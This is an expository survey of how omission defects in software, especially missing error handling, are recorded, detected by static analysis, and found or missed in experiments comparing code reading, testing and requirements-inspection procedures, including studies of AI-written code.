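The recorded share of omissions equals the true share only if omissions and other defects are recorded at the same rate. Suppose half of a program's defects are omissions, and the records include 40 percent of the omissions but 80 percent of the other defects. Omissions will then make up 33 percent of the recorded defects.

*a* is probably low. In the refund example, an employee who tries to refund part of an order will notice at once that the program does not allow it. The missing limit will be noticed only if someone refunds an order twice and the bookkeeper spots it. The missing branch for a provider that fails to answer matters only when that happens, and then the staff may blame the provider. After a year of use, the shop's records might contain only one of the three omissions.

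Even an omission that someone notices may not be counted as a defect. The employee could report the lack of partial refunds as an error or request them as a new feature. The forms Glass used had a separate box for revision requests, and he studied only the errors. At Ericsson, 21 of the 362 reports turned out to be change requests. Some such requests are for things the software should have done from the start, particularly where the original requirements did not mention them.

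Other habits raise the recorded share of omissions. Eldh and colleagues point out that Ericsson's designers corrected many faults in their own work without reporting them. The researchers were surprised that so few of the recorded faults were of the kinds that automatic code checkers look for, and suspected that the designers had already dealt with most of them. If these unrecorded faults were mostly wrong values and slips in the use of the programming language, *b* was low, and omissions made up a smaller share of all faults than of recorded ones. For example, if omissions were 30 percent of all defects, and 60 percent of omissions but only 30 percent of other defects were recorded, the recorded share would be 46 percent.

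The same limitation affects measures of how well an inspection works. Fagan defined an inspection's efficiency as the errors it found divided by all the errors in the product beforehand. Nobody knows that total, so in practice people use the number of errors found by some later date. At Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines and testing found another 8, for an efficiency of 38/46, or 82 percent. Neither number includes omissions that nobody had noticed by then.

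IBM suggested using such a rate to predict how many errors remain. If inspections usually find half of the errors and one has just found ten, about ten are left. Predicting omissions would require a separate rate, and a team that has overlooked the same kind of omission for years will calculate a rate that is too high. Acceptance testing and six months of use added no errors to the Aetna total. Perhaps none were left, or perhaps no customer's policy had yet required the missing case.

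## Missing error handling in failure studies and code analysis

The refund code has no branch for a provider that does not respond. This omission is a common one, in which a program calls something that can fail and does not handle the failure. Project records capture these omissions poorly because no one notices them until the failure happens. But researchers can search for them directly in the code, because the error codes that functions return often show what can go wrong.

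### Four forms of the omission

Suppose that `send_back` returns "ok", "declined" or "no answer". The original refund code has an unchecked result, because it discards whatever comes back:

```
provider.send_back(payment.id, payment.amount)
order.status = "refunded"
```

In many languages, a function can also signal failure by raising an exception, which stops the program unless some code catches it. The code that runs when this happens is called a handler. With an ignored error, the handler does nothing, or only writes a line to a log. (`pass` is Python's instruction to do nothing.)

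```
try:
    provider.send_back(payment.id, payment.amount)
except:
    pass
order.status = "refunded"
```

A lost error reaches one function but not the function that has to act on it. Here `send_money` logs the problem and returns nothing, so `refund` has no result to check:

```
def send_money(payment):
    result = provider.send_back(payment.id, payment.amount)
    if result != "ok": log(result)

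def refund(order):
    send_money(find_payment(order))
    order.status = "refunded"
```

An unfinished handler contains a note about work that the programmer never did:

```
try:
    provider.send_back(payment.id, payment.amount)
except NoAnswer:
    log("no answer")   # TODO: find out whether the money moved
order.status = "refunded"
```

All four versions mark the order as refunded without finding out whether the money moved. The version with the unchecked result has no error handling. The other three contain lines that look like error handling, so a reviewer who only asks whether the code deals with errors may miss the defect. The forms also overlap. The unfinished handler above only logs, so a researcher could also count it as an ignored error.

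### Catastrophic failures in distributed systems

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied a random sample of 198 severe failures that users had reported since 2010 in five distributed data systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Two people examined each failure separately before agreeing on a classification, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures.

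In 48 cases, all or most users lost access to the system or lost data. This surprised the researchers, because engineers had designed these systems to keep running when individual machines fail. In 44 of the 48, the software signalled an error that need not have been serious, then handled it incorrectly. Only 25 percent of the less severe failures involved incorrect error handling.

| What was wrong with the handling | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures | What would have exposed it |
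|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error | 25 percent | Reading the handler |
| The handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8 percent | Reading the handler |
| The handler contained a "TODO" or similar note | 2 percent | Reading the handler |
| The handler failed whenever it ran, for reasons specific to the system | 23 percent | Any test that ran the handler |
| The handler failed only in circumstances nobody had foreseen | 34 percent | Knowledge of the system and of how it can fail |
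| Nothing; the cause lay elsewhere | 8 percent | |

Simple tests or careful reading would have exposed the defects behind 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. In one of them, HBase was splitting a large table in two and had removed the record of the old table when an error stopped it from creating the new ones. The handler only logged "split failed", so the data was lost. Programmers fixed this by adding a retry. In MapReduce, a handler with a "TODO" note left jobs hanging after a rare restart, and a user reported having to log in to each of 4,000 machines to stop them.

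Some of these defects are defects of commission, such as a handler that shuts down the whole system. But some of the complex defects are omissions that no simple rule would find. In one case, a client computer with faulty memory reported almost every block of data it read as damaged. HDFS marked the stored copies as unrecoverable for everyone without checking whether they were damaged.

Developers had failed to check for the error in only one case, in Redis, which is written in C. The other four systems are written in Java, whose compiler rejects a program that neither catches nor passes on certain exceptions. The compiler does not check whether the handler does anything useful, and programmers sometimes write an empty one just to make the program compile. Yuan and colleagues found five such handlers in their own code.

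Test coverage would have helped here because the handlers in the distributed systems existed, but nobody had run them. It missed the recoverable error in Google's example because that error had no branch of its own. Running a handler can still be difficult, since some errors occur only after a rare sequence of events. The study recommends starting from the handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

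The 92 percent figure does not measure how likely a bad handler is to bring down a system, because the sample contains only failures. It excludes errors that the same programs handled correctly and bad handlers that never ran.

The team built Aspirator, a static analysis tool (a program that examines code without running it), to see how often the simple mistakes occur in working code. Aspirator finds each instruction that can raise an exception and the handler that would catch it. It warns if the handler is empty, only logs, contains "TODO" or "FIXME", or shuts the system down after catching a broad class of errors. It does not warn about an empty handler if the next lines test a value that the failed code should have set.

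Across nine systems with 36,745 handlers, Aspirator found 121 defects that could cause a failure, of which 101 were ignored errors. It also found 379 bad practices whose consequences the researchers couldn't determine, and gave 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the findings to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. One developer objected, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". An empty handler in HBase carried the comment "Will never happen", but the error could occur if a number grew too large for its storage, and data could then be lost.

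### Error codes that file systems drop

Linux is written in C, where a caller can discard a function's result. *EIO* (Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues, 2008) searched for discarded error codes in every file system in one version of Linux and in three major groups of storage drivers. Its tool traced 34 basic error codes from the function that first returns each one, through every function that passes it on, to the place where it stops. The tool counted an error as handled if any condition tested the variable that held it, even if the program then did nothing about it. It could therefore find unchecked results and lost errors, but not ignored errors or unfinished handlers.

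For 1,153 (13 percent) of the 9,022 calls that could return one of these error codes, the caller did not save the code. The researchers had already removed 39 false alarms, most of them cases where the program detected the same failure in another way.

The omissions were concentrated in operations that write data. File systems dropped the error code in 177 of 904 calls related to writing (20 percent) and in 26 of 603 related to reading (4 percent). A program that ignores a failed write may report that the data is safe when it is not.

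The team confirmed some of these losses by making disk operations fail on purpose. After a crash, Linux can repair a file system from a journal of recent changes. The function that writes the repaired data to disk returned an error when the disk failed, but the recovery function that called it discarded the result. In another experiment, a server lost an error from its disk, so the error never reached the computer that had sent the data, and software on that computer could not have checked for it.

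Gunawi and colleagues suspected that many of the omissions were deliberate. In their experience, a file system with no way to recover from a failure tends to ignore the error. *Towards Reliable Storage Systems* (Gunawi, 2009) quotes a comment from the ext3 file system's source code: "There's no way of reporting error ... to userspace. So ignore it." (Userspace means ordinary programs, as opposed to the operating system.) Adding a check at that line would achieve little, because the design provides no way to report the error to those programs.

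In the follow-up *Error Propagation Analysis for File Systems* (2009), Rubio González, Gunawi and colleagues also tracked errors that a program saves and then overwrites, or loses when the variable holding them disappears.

An error can also lose its meaning as it passes up through layers of software, even if it is still reported. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a case in software that runs language-model agents. A model provider refused a request because the account had used up its free quota, and its response gave that reason. One layer wrapped the response in a general server error, the next discarded the text, and the last reported only a code and a short phrase. In such software, the recipient is often another language model, which may invent an explanation for an error it cannot interpret. In the same system, a summary function counted checks that had failed but not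 checks that had crashed, so it reported no problems when many checks had not worked.

### Inferring the rule from other callers

Gunawi and colleagues knew what they were looking for, because Linux has a standard list of error codes. Many programs have no such list, and nobody has written down which functions can fail. Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, found a reference in the code itself. If almost every caller of a function checks its result, the programmers probably believe that it can fail, and a caller that doesn't check is probably a mistake. Their tool works as follows:

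1. Assume that every function can fail.
2. Go through every call and record whether the caller tests the result before using it.
3. For each function, count all the callers (*n*) and the callers that check (*e*).
4. Calculate a score for each function from these counts, and sort the unchecked calls by that score.
5. Have a person read the list from the top, and stop when false alarms become too frequent.

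The score compares the share of callers that check with an expected share *p*<sub>0</sub>, which the researchers usually set at 0.9:

z = (*e*/*n* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*n*).

Suppose the shop's program calls `send_back` in 50 places, for cancelled orders, returned goods and so on, and 48 of them check the result. The share is 0.96, and z is 0.06/0.042, or about 1.4. The two unchecked calls, one of them in the refund code, appear high on the list. If 480 of 500 calls checked the result, the share would be the same, but z would be 4.5, because that share is less likely to be a coincidence in a larger sample.

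Engler and colleagues applied the method to functions that return a null pointer (an empty reference) when they fail. Of the warnings they inspected in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems, 195 were real defects and 37 were false alarms. In 116 of the real defects, the researchers had not previously known that the function could fail, so a person working from a list of known risky functions would have missed them.

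Now suppose that only 2 of the 50 callers check. The score falls to about −20, and the 48 omissions drop to the bottom of the list. Engler and colleagues also used the counts in reverse, because a check that almost no other caller makes often means that the programmer has misunderstood the function. In the shop, this would flag the two correct callers as suspect.

Gunawi and colleagues' counts show that this is a practical problem. The table applies the formula to three of the Linux functions they describe.

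| Function | Callers that keep the error code | z |
|---|---|---|
| `ide_setup_pci_device` | 32 of 33 | 1.3 |
| `filemap_fdatawait` | 7 of 29 | −11.8 |
| `unregister_filesystem` | 1 of 54 | −21.6 |

The single bad call to the first function would rank high. Gunawi and colleagues thought it might be safe to ignore the result of `unregister_filesystem`, since nearly every programmer did. But they regarded the 22 bad calls to `filemap_fdatawait` as real flaws, because that function has only one way to report a failed write. Both functions have very low scores, so one cannot tell from the counts which function's result is safe to ignore.

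Of the 1,153 calls that dropped an error code, about 871 (76 percent) were to functions whose error codes most callers dropped, and only 80 were to functions where fewer than a fifth of callers did. Comparing each call with what most callers do would therefore have been a poor way to find most of these omissions, though nobody established how many of the 871 were harmful. Gunawi and colleagues required a check in every case instead of using majority behaviour as the standard.

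Later researchers used data mining to infer more complex rules, and some searched the history of changes as well as the current code. These methods still need enough examples. If the refund code is the only caller of `send_back`, there is nothing to compare it with. The callers should also reflect independent decisions. If one coding agent wrote 48 of the 50 calls and left out the check each time, the majority would reflect only that agent's habit.

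### Error handling in AI-written code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found that the most common problem in the AI-written code they surveyed was a handler that catches every kind of error alike. They collected 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that five AI coding tools had made in public projects up to early 2026. They ran static analysis tools on each changed file before and after the commit, and attributed new problems on the changed lines to the AI tool. These handlers accounted for 41,374 of the 484,366 new problems. All of them were in Python, where they made up 15 percent of the new problems.

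Some of the handlers hide failures completely. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code added a handler that catches any error in loading a data file and does nothing. A commit corrected it within hours. But the rule flags every broad handler, including those that report the error and stop safely, and it misses empty handlers that catch only one specific error, so the 41,374 is not a count of hidden failures.

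An exception handler that does nothing can be worse than no handler. If `send_back` raises an exception that the refund function does not catch, the function stops before it marks the order as refunded, and staff see that something went wrong. If an agent adds `except: pass`, the function continues and marks the order as refunded, even though the refund may never have happened. Seeing error handling in the diff could also reassure a reviewer.

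The survey has no comparison group of human commits, so it does not establish that AI tools write more of these handlers than people do. The AI tools also removed slightly more "code smells", the category that includes broad handlers, than they added (439,817 removed and 432,748 added).

Tests seldom run the error handlers that coding agents write. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran the test suites of projects that had accepted agents' pull requests and recorded which added lines the tests ran. They obtained results for 213 pull requests in Java and 1,664 in Python.

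| Lines that agents added | Java: share that no test ran | Python: share that no test ran |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in "try" and "catch" blocks | 86 percent of 43 | 81 percent of 1,356 |
| Statements that raise an error | 68 percent of 80 | 82 percent of 536 |
| Function calls | 37 percent of 403 | 74 percent of 4,516 |
| Assignments | 16 percent of 671 | 63 percent of 9,472 |

In Java, tests missed much more of the error handling than of the ordinary code, but the highest figure is based on only 43 lines. In Python, tests missed most of the ordinary code too. An untested handler may be correct, and this study also has no human comparison. Still, 23 percent of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied came from defects that any test of the handler would have exposed, and the coverage results suggest that such defects in agents' code would often reach users.

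Models also leave checks out altogether. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analysed 86,726 failed programs written by seven models. The programs had either not compiled or crashed, and the researchers observed that the code often lacked basic checks on its input or its use of memory. They studied only programs that failed, so their sample can't show how often models omit such checks in general.

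A model asked to add missing error handling can fail even when it identifies what to check. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes a function that sends a web request and must raise a particular error if the request fails. The model put the check in the right place but used names that did not exist in the project, so the code did not compile. A programmer would notice this mistake at once, whereas an empty handler compiles and runs without an error message.

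Liu and colleagues also found an omission similar to the refund code's failure to handle a provider that doesn't respond. In December 2024 the coding agent Devin added a web request with no time limit, so the program could wait forever if the server never responded. The request was unchanged in the latest version they examined. Their tools detected the omission because a missing time limit on a web request is a known problem with its own rule, but no general rule specifies what a shop should do when it cannot tell whether a refund went through.

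## Experiments on whether missing things are harder to find than wrong ones

Project records cannot show whether people overlook omissions more often than other defects, because nobody knows how many of each a program contained. Experimenters therefore test people on programs with defects that the experimenters already know. Some are the original programmer's mistakes, and others are seeded defects, which the experimenters added. The detection rate is the share of the known defects that a person finds.

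### Reading and testing compared

Between 1982 and 1984, Basili and Selby ran such an experiment with 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and the company Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals had ten years' experience on average. The material was four short programs: a text formatter, a program that plots points on a grid, a set of routines for handling lists, and a program that maintains a bibliography. Together they had 34 defects, 10 of them omissions and 24 commissions. Each person worked on three of the programs and used a different technique on each:

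- Code reading: the reader compared the code with the specification by stepwise abstraction, without running the program.
- Functional testing: the tester had the specification and could run the program, but did not see the code. The tester divided the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tried examples from each group and from the boundaries between them.
- Structural testing: the tester had the code and a description of the input format, and devised tests that would together run every statement. Testers received the specification only after they had finished running the program, so they could use it to judge the output but not to choose the tests.

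| Average detection rate | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 56 percent | 61 percent | 39 percent | 52 percent |
| Commissions | 54 percent | 54 percent | 44 percent | 51 percent |

Overall, people found omissions about as often as commissions. Only the structural testers did worse on omissions. The readers and the functional testers both found significantly more omissions than the structural testers did, and did not differ significantly from each other. The structural testers also found fewer commissions than the functional testers, but that gap was only 9 percentage points, compared with 22 for omissions.

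Basili and Selby also reported that 44 percent of the structural testers found no omissions in the program they tested. Each program had only one to four omissions, so this is less striking than it sounds. Someone testing the list routines, which had one omission, could score only 0 or 100 percent. These small numbers help explain why individual scores for omissions varied so widely, with a standard deviation of about 40 points for every technique.

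### Why tests based on the code miss omissions

Pezzè and Young (2007) justify statement coverage on the grounds that a test can reveal a fault in a statement only by executing that statement. But an omission has no statement to execute. In the refund example, a structural tester could stop after one full refund, which runs all five lines. A functional tester who reads "in full or in part" would also try a partial refund.

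Branch testing is stricter because it requires every decision in the program to go each way at least once. This exposes some omissions, but not the one in the Google Testing Blog's example, where the code has no branch for the recoverable error. The tests for a fatal error and for success already take the only decision both ways, so neither branch testing nor any other rule based on the existing branches requires a test for the recoverable error.

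Structural testers can still come across an omission by accident. Basili and Selby secretly recorded the inputs that testers tried, so they knew which defects had been visible in the output, including those the testers didn't report. When visible but unreported omissions are added to the reported ones, structural tests appear to have exposed about 60 percent of the omissions and functional tests about 77 percent. These totals are approximate because the recordings cover only 61 of the 74 testers.

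Four of the ten omissions illustrate why some are easier to hit by accident than others:

| Program | What is missing | Input that exposes it | What would suggest that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| List routines | A step that saves an element before overwriting it, so reversing 1, 2, 3 gives 3, 2, 3 | A list of several different elements | Almost any realistic test |
| Plotter | Code for points below the horizontal axis | A point with a negative y-value | The specification, which allows negative numbers |
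| Bibliography | A check that no two references in the main file have the same key | Two references with the same key | The specification, which says that keys are unique |
| Bibliography | A check that there is room for another keyword | More than 500 different keywords | The code, which reserves 500 places |

Structural testers have an advantage in finding the last omission. The specification gives no maximum number of keywords, so a functional tester has no particular reason to try 501, but anyone who sees the code can find the limit. Functional testing does better only when the specification contains the missing item.

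Running more of the code would not have closed the gap, because the professionals' tests already ran 97 percent of the statements on average. Coverage did not differ significantly between functional and structural testers, and people whose tests covered more statements did not find more defects. Pezzè and Young describe a better use for coverage: examining the code that the tests did not run. That code may handle a case missing from the specification, so coverage can help find omissions in the specification or the tests, even though it is not very useful for finding omissions in the code.

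### What happened when others repeated the experiment

According to *Functional testing, structural testing, and code reading*, Kamsties and Lott repeated the experiment and built a package of materials for others to use, and Wood and colleagues then ran the experiment again. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, used adapted versions of these materials in eight experiments with 455 students in Spain and Uruguay. The students worked on three C programs of 146 to 209 lines each. Each program had seven seeded defects, three of them omissions: a missing error message, a missing starting value and a missing condition.

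Functional testing and branch testing did equally well, whatever the type of defect. On average, the functional testers' tests could expose 79 percent of the defects and the branch testers' tests 78 percent. But Juristo and colleagues had chosen only defects that all three techniques could detect if applied properly, which excluded any omission that a tester could miss while following the rules of branch testing. The result therefore does not show that structural testing finds omissions in general as well as functional testing does, so it need not contradict Basili and Selby. Branch testing is also more demanding than the statement coverage that Basili and Selby used.

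Code readers found only 47 percent of the defects. The comparison favours testing, because testers got credit for any defect their tests could expose, while readers got credit only for defects they reported. In Basili and Selby's experiment, testers reported only about 70 percent of the defects their tests exposed.

The readers' results are more useful for comparing omissions with commissions, because three of the defect types had both a missing and a wrong version. Readers tended to find a missing error message more often than a misspelled one, and a missing starting value more often than a wrong one. But they found a wrong condition more often than a missing one. Differences of this kind between the techniques were statistically significant in four of the six experiments that included code reading.

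Even these patterns did not hold across programs. Defects with the same label, such as missing conditions, could be easy to find in one program and hard in another, and Juristo and colleagues concluded that their classification did not separate defects usefully. How easily a reader notices a missing condition probably depends on how clearly the specification states the requirement and on the surrounding code, neither of which is part of the label.

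### Overlooking causes that a diagram leaves out

People may also be slow to notice absences for reasons unrelated to software. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 that used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many delays each cause in the diagram accounted for.

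One group saw six named causes (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two other groups each saw only three of the named causes, plus "all other problems". All groups had instructions stating that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

Students with the full diagram attributed about 39 of the 100 delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 8 to "all other problems". Students whose diagram left out those three causes should therefore have put about 47 delays under "all other problems". They put only about twice as many there as the first group did, and raised their estimates for the causes they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience adjusted almost as little for the missing causes. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram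 thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

Several explanations would fit these results. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three of them. Availability means that people don't think of causes the diagram leaves out. Ambiguity means that they are unsure where a cause belongs, and might file a faulty starter under "battery". Credibility means that they assume whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Inspectors could need different help depending on which explanation applies, such as a better list of cases if they cannot think of a missing one, or a reason to doubt the document if they trust it too much.

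The students and mechanics estimated frequencies and were not asked to find the missing branches, so the experiment does not give a detection rate for omissions. But it suggests that an inspector who has worked through a checklist of common failures may underestimate how many others remain, even if the list ends with a reminder to look for them.

Basili and Selby's professionals were similarly overconfident. On average, they thought they had found 75 percent of the defects when they had found 50 percent. The code readers judged their own performance best, with a correlation of 0.79 between their estimates and their results. The functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results. They had found the most omissions on average, but without seeing the code they had little way of judging what they had missed.

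In a related finding, known as the feature-positive effect, people and animals learn a rule more easily when the signal is the presence of a feature than when it is the absence of one. A programmer may likewise learn to distrust a particular instruction after it has caused a few failures, but take longer to learn that a web request without a time limit is a warning sign.

### What seeded omissions leave out

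Experimenters can seed only the omissions they think of. Using real defects reduces this problem but does not remove it, because somebody must already have found them. All the defects in Basili and Selby's list routines and bibliography program came from the programs' development, but an omission that everyone had missed would not have been among the 34. If a participant had noticed one, it would not have counted towards the detection rate.

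A seeded omission can also leave traces. Suppose that an experimenter takes a correct refund program and deletes the check on the total refunded:

```
def refund(order, amount):
    payment = find_payment(order)
    already_refunded = total_refunds(order)
    provider.send_back(payment.id, amount)
```

The third line calculates a total that the program never uses. A careful reader will wonder what it was for, and may work out that a check is missing. A programmer who had never thought of a limit would not have written that line, so a real omission of this kind would be harder to spot. Experimenters can remove such traces only if they notice them, so detection rates for omissions made by deleting code may be higher than the rates for real ones.

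The programs also have to be small enough for people to finish in one session, and the defects must not hide one another. Juristo and colleagues wanted to seed more defects in each program but could not without some masking others. Masking makes it hard to study the omission of a whole feature, which can hide any defect in the parts that depend on it. A 200-line program also cannot reproduce omissions that involve several distant parts of a large system, like those that Glass blamed on programmers losing track of connections.

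Seeding works better for comparing techniques. If two groups look for the same omission in the same program, both see any traces the seeding left, so a large difference in detection rates probably comes from the technique. The comparison still covers only the defects used, as the equal scores for functional and branch testing illustrate.

The most important limit of these experiments is that everyone received a written specification at some point, and Basili and Selby excluded defects in the specifications themselves. Under those conditions, omissions were not generally harder to find. People who compared a program with its specification found omissions about as often as commissions, and people who chose their tests from the code alone found fewer omissions. We can learn little from these results about the refund limit or the silent provider, because the shop's request mentions neither. Inspectors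 of a requirements document face the same problem with every missing requirement, because the document they are checking is itself the specification.

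## Experiments with reading instructions aimed at one class of defect

Defect-based reading gives each inspector of a requirements document a procedure for finding one class of defect. The inspector lists items in the document, such as events or data values, then checks the lists for gaps and conflicts. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) found in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* that teams reading this way detected more defects than teams using ad hoc or checklist-based reading. Three later experiments in Europe mostly failed to confirm the advantage.

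The idea came from David Parnas and David Weiss, who argued that inspections suffer when inspectors have neither specific responsibilities nor a systematic way of meeting them. A checklist doesn't solve this, because a reader given the question "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" knows what to check but not how to check it. If three people read with the same general instructions, they may also find the same defects and miss the same ones.

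### The documents and the three procedures

The documents described event-driven control systems, which react to changes they monitor, such as water rising past a limit. One 24-page document covered the monitoring of a steam generator, and another of 31 pages covered a car's cruise control. Each had an overview in plain English, but the rest was in SCR, a formal notation that sets out requirements in tables. The tables depend on modes, which are system states such as "off" or "cruising".

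Porter and colleagues wrote three procedures:

- Data type consistency: the reader lists every data object in the overview, records its type, units, acceptable values, starting value and failure value, and checks each use of the object against that record.
- Incorrect functionality: the reader checks that each output suits its purpose, and works out what must be true while the system is in each mode. The reader then looks for events that would break that condition or leave the system stuck in a mode.
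- Missing or ambiguous functionality: the reader lists the events that matter to each requirement and each mode, and looks for sequences of events that have no defined result or more than one.

All readers received a classification of defects with four kinds of omission (missing functionality, performance, interface and environment) and four kinds of commission. Ad hoc readers got nothing else, though this was more help than just an instruction to find defects. Checklist readers also got 29 questions, ten of them about omissions. Each defect-based reader got one of the three procedures, which turned some of the checklist's questions into steps.

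### Following the procedure for missing functionality

Suppose the online shop set out its refund rules in a table:

| Mode of the order | Event | Amount sent | New mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Staff request a full refund | Price of the order | Refunded |
| Paid | Staff request a partial refund | Amount entered | Paid |

The reader takes three steps:

1. List the precision, response time and similar limits that each function needs, and check that the document states them. The shop's table does not say how long the program should wait for the payment provider. A reader who notices this will probably go on to ask what happens if the provider never answers.
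2. List the events that each requirement depends on. Look for a sequence of events that could produce several different outputs, and for one that would produce none. A full refund followed by a second request produces none, because the table has no row for an order already refunded. The reader has found a missing requirement.
3. List the events for each mode, and look for a sequence that could lead to two different modes. If staff enter 80 euros as a "partial" refund on an 80-euro order, both rows arguably apply, and the order could end up as either paid or refunded. This is an ambiguity.

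Only two of the procedure's four questions concern something missing. One is whether the document states every precision, and the other is whether some sequence produces no output. Step 3 has no question about a sequence for which the document gives no next mode.

The reader can also combine only the events on the list. If "the provider does not answer" is not on it, no sequence will include it. The checklist deals with this omission more directly, with a question about whether the document covers undesired events and specifies the responses to them, though the reader still has to think of the events.

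The procedure does not reveal the missing limit on refunds either. Partial refunds of 50 and 60 euros on an 80-euro order each produce exactly one output, so the reader finds nothing wrong at step 2. The data type procedure would work better, because its reader has to record any limits on the amount and ask whether a calculation could exceed them. Readers assigned to defect classes other than missing functionality can therefore find omissions too.

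### The 1995 experiment

The participants were 48 graduate students taking a course in formal methods, in two runs of 24. More than half had worked in industry for at least two years. After two 75-minute lectures and a practice inspection of a document about lifts, the students worked in teams of three, and each team inspected both of the main documents. Each student had two hours alone with a document before the team met to compile a joint list of defects. In a defect-based team, each member followed a different procedure.

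The experimenters found 42 defects in the water-level document and 26 in the cruise control document. They had seeded none of these defects, which were either in the original texts or introduced accidentally when the experimenters adapted them.

Eighteen professional developers at Lucent Technologies later repeated the students' experiment, and Porter and Votta published both sets of results in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

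| Average team detection rate | Ad hoc | Checklist | Defect-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43 percent | 41 percent | 57 percent |
| Students, cruise control | 31 percent | 24 percent | 45 percent |
| Professionals, water level | 24 percent | 17 percent | 43 percent |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27 percent | 15 percent | 33 percent |

Across both documents, student teams using defect-based reading found 51 percent of the defects, and the other teams found 35 percent. The difference between checklist and ad hoc reading was not statistically significant.

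These averages are for teams, and individuals found fewer. In one defect-based inspection of the water-level document, the three readers found 6, 9 and 18 of the 42 defects, while the team's list contained 23. The individual rates were thus 14, 21 and 43 percent, and the team's was 55 percent. (Whether the meeting itself adds anything is a separate question.)

Practice probably does not explain the result, because scores did not differ significantly between the first and second rounds. It could have favoured defect-based reading, since eight of the students' eleven defect-based inspections took place in the second round. This happened because teams that began with defect-based reading had to keep it for the second document, while other teams could switch to it. The experimenters set this rule because they worried that people who had learned a procedure would go on using parts of it.

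The most important finding is that readers who followed a procedure found more of the defects it targeted than ad hoc and checklist readers did, and no fewer of the others. The team scores also suggest that the procedures did not make readers ignore other defects. Porter and Votta estimated that the three procedures together covered less than half of the defects, yet one student team found 74 percent of those in the water-level document. If the estimate holds for this document, the team must have found more than 24 percent of its defects without a procedure that covered them.

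Porter and colleagues reported the finding for the three procedures together, so it does not show that the missing-functionality procedure worked on its own. A separate result would also be hard to interpret, because that procedure covers ambiguous requirements as well as missing ones.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the procedures, because the defect-based teams differed from the others both in following procedures and in dividing the work. Three readers who each took a third of the checklist might have gained some of the same advantage. An experiment would need such a group to separate the two effects.

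### Professional developers

Defect-based reading also did better at Lucent, where it found 38 percent of the defects, against 21 percent for the other two techniques combined. The gain of 17 percentage points is close to the students' 16, but it is based on only twelve inspections, four for each technique. Three teams carried out the four defect-based inspections, which found 27, 31, 38 and 55 percent of the defects.

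The professionals found about 16 percent of the defects with a checklist and 25 percent with ad hoc reading, a significant difference. Perhaps the checklist's 29 questions took up time that ad hoc readers spent on the document, but the experiment did not test this.

The professionals also scored lower than the students with every technique. Porter and Votta do not explain the gap. The students were studying formal methods and may have found the tables easier to read. The professionals scheduled their own sessions, though none reported breaking the time guidelines.

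Porter and Votta's replication confirms that defect-based teams found more defects overall. However, they give no results by class of defect, so the replication provides no evidence on whether each reader found more of the targeted defects, or on missing functionality in particular.

### Independent replications

Other researchers used the same two documents. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarises their results and those of the earlier experiments. In the table, "no" means the researchers found no statistically significant advantage for defect-based reading.

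| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | More defects overall | More of the targeted defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland (Porter and colleagues) | 48, university | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes | Yes |
| Lucent (Porter and Votta) | 18, industry | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes | Not reported |
| Bari (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) | 30, university | Ad hoc and checklist | No | No |
| Strathclyde (Miller, Wood and Roper, 1998) | 50, university | Checklist | Only for cruise control | None listed |
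| Linköping (Sandahl and others, 1998) | 24, university | Checklist | No | None listed |

After these replications, the claim about targeted defects is much weaker than the claim about totals. Regnell and colleagues list a separate result on targeted defects for only one replication, Bari, where the advantage did not appear. Their summary has no separate figure for missing functionality from any of the five experiments. A team that adopted the missing-functionality procedure to catch missing requirements would be relying mainly on the procedure's design and on one positive result that combines it with two other procedures.

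The finding that checklists perform poorly has held up better. Checklist readers did no better than ad hoc readers at Maryland, Lucent or Bari, the three places where experimenters compared them. This suggests that adding "Is anything missing?" to a checklist may not help readers catch omissions, although none of the three results is for omissions alone.

### Why the results differ

Chance is one possible reason. Scores varied widely even among teams using the same technique. The students' defect-based teams found between 40 and 74 percent of the water-level defects, and the standard deviation within a technique was about 11 points in the student data. With that much variation, an experiment with five inspections per technique would have only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference if the true advantage were 16 points. A "no" in the table is therefore weak evidence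 that defect-based reading makes no difference.

But chance alone may not explain the differences between the experiments' results. Regnell and colleagues describe a 1999 meta-analysis by Hayes, who pooled the five experiments and found that the effect sizes were too inconsistent to treat as estimates of one common effect. The Maryland and Lucent results were the most alike. Hayes suggested that this was because their participants knew the notation better and because cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones, but could not test either explanation with the available data.

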